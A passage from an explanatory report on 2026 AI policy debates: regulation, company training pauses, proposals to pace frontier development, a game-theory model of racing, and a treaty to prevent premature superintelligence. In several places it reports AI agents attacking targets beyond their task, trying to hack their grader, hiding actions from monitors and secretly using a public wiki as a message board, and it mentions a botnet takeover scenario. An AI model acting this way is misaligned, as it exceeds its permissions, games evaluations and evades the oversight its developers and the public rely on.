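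| **California and New York** | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | The state shows that the developer broke the rules |
| **Illinois, AI therapy** | No therapy by AI | Nobody; the ban applies even if a product is safe |
| **White House accord** | Internal controls and outside audits | Nobody; the promises are voluntary |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. But its high-risk category mostly covers uses such as screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. A company selling CV-sorting software will have to show in advance that it meets the requirements, while a company that trains a model with dangerous abilities has to manage the risk and report what goes wrong. The act puts the heavier burden on the product that could do less harm, probably because regulators know how to test a hiring program for bias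 but don't yet know how to test a model for everything it might do.

The European Union has also postponed the high-risk duties. Most were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, while those for AI built into regulated products have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The first delay, of 16 months, is much longer than any listed in the table of pauses. It is itself harmful if the rules would have prevented harm in the meantime.

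California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer can release a risky model as long as it publishes its safety plan and reports serious incidents. Both states considered stricter rules. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

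State politicians are more willing to ban narrow uses of AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. In January 2026 a California senator proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in chatbots, to give regulators time to write safety rules. People can easily do without or replace the products these bans cover, so they lose much less than they would from a halt to general-purpose models. But the bans don't address the dangers that worried the signatories of the 2023 letter.

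OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. It adds outside auditors and a responsible committee on each company's board, but no penalty for a company that ignores them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued for a stricter standard than any of these. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous. The requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer during training, when the 2026 accidents happened. So far it is the company's own proposal, and the company would still judge its own case unless a law gave somebody else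 that job.

### Judging from the companies' own accounts

Nobody can compare these companies with similar ones that heard the same warnings and carried on. Such a comparison briefly seemed possible in August, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which was slowing down, with Anthropic, which said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it had also stopped some of its riskier training.

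The stated reasons also come from the companies. Amodei says that no incident prompted the winter delay. He announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a delay could have worried new investors, which is some reason to believe him. But the delay may have had an ordinary technical cause and been presented as a safety measure because that sounds better, and outsiders cannot check. At the same time, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

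Claims that a problem is fixed need checking too. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

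Companies also decide when to disclose incidents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI knew its agents had used the wiki as a message board for weeks before the public found out. Google disclosed its incidents four months after they happened, and only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents themselves. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,000 test runs. A company that searches this hard will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look, because it will have more incidents to report.

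Nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about two companies and one kind of harm. Most of their stops followed accidents that people had already seen and survived, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a warning alone. The Astra slowdown was partly a response to a test result, but it came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Anthropic's winter delay is a clearer example of a company acting on a warning alone, if Amodei's account is right. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

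## The dispute over pacing AI and whether rivals can slow down together

While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had supported Amodei's call for pacing weeks earlier. Google probably trained those models before the call, so releasing them doesn't mean it was speeding up. But the releases show that a company can't expect its rivals to wait for it, which is why most people who want slower AI development ask for rules that bind everyone.

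### The case for pacing

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, asks only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible, because people may need "the option to buy time". The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, worry that AI will soon do AI research by itself and then advance faster than people can understand.

People who disagree about what to do next can support such a mild request. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added a comment that pacing works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary could still sign, so that one is possible if it turns out to be needed.

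In September, Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He still thinks the 2023 proposal came too early. He compares studying alignment (whether models pursue the aims their makers intend) in that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. 2026 models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly.

Two things changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The break-in did little damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause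 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The evidence for the first reason comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adds to its systems, but writing code is only part of research. The second reason rests on an incident that outside groups have investigated. People can also compare Amodei's forecast with events in 2027, though it will be hard to score because he used the word "could". If companies slow down and no botnet appears, the forecast may have helped prevent one by prompting the slowdown.

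According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use an extra year or two for alignment research, more careful day-to-day operations, longer testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The list doesn't include the results that would show it was safe to speed up again.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, as supervisors do in some banks, to check that it keeps its safety promises.
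2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to check that everyone is complying.

Dario Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who had replied that "Dario is right", later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them is a different policy from Amodei's. It would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing, and it would not stop a company from using an unreleased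 model to build the next one.

Even someone who wants AI as soon as possible might accept a slower pace. Rao (2026) offers a slogan for this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Suppose careful development would reach a goal in ten years and hurried development in eight, but hurrying brings a one in three chance of an accident that leads governments to ban the work for nine years. Hurried development would then take eleven years on average. Governments do sometimes react this way, as Japan did when it shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. But the slogan is true only if going slowly makes an accident much less likely, and nobody has measured that for AI.

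### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The law would also make every company wait before using a much more powerful new model to help build the next one, as Anthropic does for 14 days. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Safety work would be exempt.

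Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. To see why, suppose the next model takes six months to build and each new model halves the time needed for its successor. The table shows how long a company would take to build four models or ten:

| Models built | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 11 months | 13 months | 20 months |
| **10** | 12 months | 16 months | 39 months |

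Without a wait, the last six models arrive within a month, too quickly for anyone to study them. A wait of 14 or 90 days gives people at least that long with each model. If development doesn't accelerate, a 90-day wait matters much less, because a company that needs a year for each model would spend some of that time testing it anyway. So the rule has the most effect when development is accelerating, which is also when the danger is greatest. But it would slow companies by less than the table implies, because the previous model could keep doing research during the wait. The need for computing power and experiments would also prevent development time from halving for ever.

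Amodei would also make further progress depend on safety. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or use models above a certain level of capability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second option and would let a regulator set the levels. This comes closer to defining which results would end a delay.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company thinks even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor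 what the model is doing.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct piece a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. The measure is precise, but OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently, so their scores are hard to compare. A lower score doesn't show whether a model has learned to write better poetry or to hack into banks, so regulators would need other tests too. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

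Some people think both proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the law but expects companies to game the risk assessments. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The question is reasonable because only one of Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a pause, that authoritarian states might build AI first, depends on some country refusing to join.

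### The case against slowing down

Amodei himself describes the harm a slowdown might do. He survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay would mean many people die shortly before a cure arrives.

In Bostrom's timing model, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year, so a two-year delay would deprive at most about 5 per cent of those now alive of the chance of a much longer life. Even if only people now alive count, this rough estimate implies that the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about five percentage points. Amodei says the time could "greatly reduce the risk", which might mean more or less than five points, depending on how large the risk is to begin with.

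President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei also takes the danger of losing to a rival seriously. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay alone uses up between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead that size.

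This creates a problem for Amodei's own plan. Suppose American companies would reach a critical level of capability in two years and Chinese companies nine months later. The Americans could delay by at most nine months without losing the lead, but he wants a year or two. Slowing down gradually doesn't help, because the lead still shrinks by a month for every month of progress they give up.

Amodei would gain the extra time by slowing China too. The Indian Express reports that he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). If these measures slowed Chinese companies by a third, they would need a little over four years to reach the critical level, and the Americans could delay by about two years. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is more secure than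 Amodei does, especially because catching up with the best models is different from advancing beyond them.

Trump's objection is decisive against a long American slowdown with no other measures in place. It is weaker if export controls work, and it doesn't apply if China slows down too. But the controls make China less likely to agree to a slowdown. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That is unfair to his safety research, but part of his plan is to keep China behind.

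Critics in America accuse Anthropic of fearmongering. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, said in 2025 that the company takes legitimate concerns and makes "the most sensationalist version" of them, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He accepted that loss of control and widespread unemployment were worth worrying about but thought there was no evidence for the level of alarm. The break-ins of 2026 weakened that complaint because they prove that models can attack real targets without permission, but they don't prove that models could escape human control permanently.

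Sacks also calls Anthropic's policy regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He says government testing would leave models waiting in a queue and that China would win. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, adds that only large companies can afford the lawyers that such rules require. The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft of its share prospectus when Amodei published his first essay, as Outlook India notes in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

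Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies' profits depends on its design. A capability threshold would stop the most advanced company first and let others catch up, which would hurt Anthropic. But the threshold could also spare the leaders from outspending one another on each new model, much as a cartel spares its members from cutting prices. A licence that every developer needs would do more than a threshold to keep out small companies. Governments could limit the risk of protecting the leaders by applying the rules only to models near the frontier and setting the thresholds themselves, rather than letting companies set them.

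Alex Tabarrok, an economist, doubts the charge of regulatory capture because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas politicians and voters are arguing about AI in public. That is only partly reassuring, because companies also lobby in private. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, according to UA.News. One question was whether the bill would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says states should be free to set stricter rules and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted to escape competition and liability would be unlikely to make those demands, but they don't show what Anthropic would accept in private negotiations.

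A law written quickly may also be a bad one. Nobody yet knows which tests predict loss of control, so a threshold fixed in 2027 could soon be useless or block harmless models. Amodei tries to avoid this by letting an agency set and change the thresholds. But that gives officials more power, and Le Pogam complains that Amodei, who says a great deal about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling its regulators. Congress could reduce both dangers by making the rules expire after two years unless it renews them. Waiting for perfect rules is also risky if Amodei is right about the next 12 months.

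Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They could pass such a law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Why rivals race when neither wants to

Suppose America and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to slow down. Whichever gets there first gains 100 and the other gains 20. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to be first, and if only one races, it is always first. A catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing, has a 5 per cent chance if both slow down, 20 per cent if one races, and 30 per cent if both race.

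If both slow down, each expects 95 per cent of 60, which is 57. The other results follow in the same way, with America's listed first:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 57, 57 | 16, 80 |
| **America races** | 80, 16 | 42, 42 |

America does better by racing if China slows down (80 instead of 57) and also if China races (42 instead of 16). China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 42, although each would get 57 if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to slow down doesn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

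The result changes if the players fear the catastrophe more. So far it has counted only as getting nothing. If they think of it as a loss, the best choices are:

| Value of catastrophe | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Race (80 against 57) | Race (42 against 16) |
| **−200** | Slow (47 against 40) | Race (−18 against −24) |
| **−300** | Slow (42 against 20) | Slow (−44 against −48) |

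In the middle row, each side wants to slow down as long as it believes the other will. Neither has a reason to cheat, so they mainly need reassurance. In the bottom row, each would slow down even if the other did not. A warning that convinces both governments could therefore change the outcome without any treaty, but one that convinces only America could leave it slowing down while China races.

Fear of catastrophe gives a country a reason to slow down only if its own racing adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whether one country races or two. Once China is racing, America can't make itself safer by slowing down, so it does better by racing, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Some executives may reason this way when they say they are frightened of AI and build it anyway.

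The value of coming second matters as much as the fear of catastrophe. If the runner-up gained 80 instead of 20, each side would get 85.5 if both slowed down, more than the 80 it would get by racing while its rival slowed down. If its rival raced, it would get 64 by slowing down and 63 by racing. Slowing down would be the best choice whatever the rival did, even with catastrophe still valued at zero. Two rivals who promised to share medical discoveries and not to use AI to dominate each other would be closer to these payoffs, if they could trust the promise. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" thinks second place is worth almost nothing, which makes racing more attractive.

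The third important variable is the chance of catching a cheat. If inspectors detect secret racing early enough for the other side to start racing too, the cheat gets 42 instead of 80. With the original numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 61 per cent. Fear of catastrophe can make up for imperfect inspections, because if both sides value catastrophe at −100, a 17 per cent chance of detection is enough.

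These numbers are only illustrations, and real governments have more options than racing or slowing down. They can change course each year, and officials within the same government may disagree about the risk. An agreement is also harder with more players, since any one of them can undermine it by racing.

### Checking on rivals

The evaluators in Amodei's first step would raise the chance of catching a company that breaks its promises. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. The voluntary White House accord encourages similar arrangements. But Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. That weakens the check considerably, because an evaluator who sees only what the company selects may miss a secret training run.

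Openness can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can finish sooner by taking less care. They found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. When two teams know they are close, both the leader and the one behind have a strong reason to cut corners.

This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores as its models improve. The company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Sharing information about safeguards would help with that. Sharing information about capabilities could help enforce a limit everyone has accepted, but without one it may only show rivals how fast they must improve to keep up.

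### A treaty against premature superintelligence

An agreement between countries would need inspectors to check on governments that have reason to hide their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how they might do this. It proposes a coalition, led by America and China, that would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed. Developers could do runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations under supervision, and people could keep using existing models.

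Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a registered building that inspectors could monitor. Working at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so smaller groups could not easily break it. Inspectors would trace new chips from the factory to the data centre and check how their owners used them. This is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide.

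The treaty forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer, because better algorithms reduce the computing developers need. If they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, roughly 12 times the size of GPT-4's. The treaty relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying to enforce the ban. Research is much harder to check, since a mathematician with a good idea needs no data centre, so inspectors would catch a much smaller share of violations. By the earlier arithmetic, such a ban could still hold if governments were very afraid of the result.

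Enforcement could also be dangerous. Treaty members would begin with measures such as sanctions but could disable or destroy facilities as a last resort. This carries the same risk of nuclear war as the air strikes Yudkowsky proposed. Monitoring research would give governments power over scientists that they might keep after the danger had passed.

The paper acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty and that progress in AI could make its limits less effective. If governments wait for clearer evidence of danger, that progress may let companies train dangerous models with too few chips for inspectors to notice. Building the means of inspection now, as requested in the July statement, would keep the treaty possible without committing anyone to it.

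### What America and China have agreed

In September, the American and Chinese governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, Chinese officials without the channel might mistake it for an attack by the American government.

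Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected America and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later his government restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China objected, as Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule may help America keep its lead, but it gives China another reason to think that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

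Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on basic safety rules. That seems doubtful, because Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

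Bessent described a specific agreement that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. China's state news agency reported only a general call from Xi to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Bessent is right, this extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is useful, but it covers only military use of AI and does not limit how fast companies develop it.

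By early December neither the governments nor the leading companies had announced a shared limit on the pace of development. Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The exchange of testing methods may matter more for pacing than the military promise, because the two governments can't check whether either has exceeded a limit unless they agree on how to measure a model's abilities.
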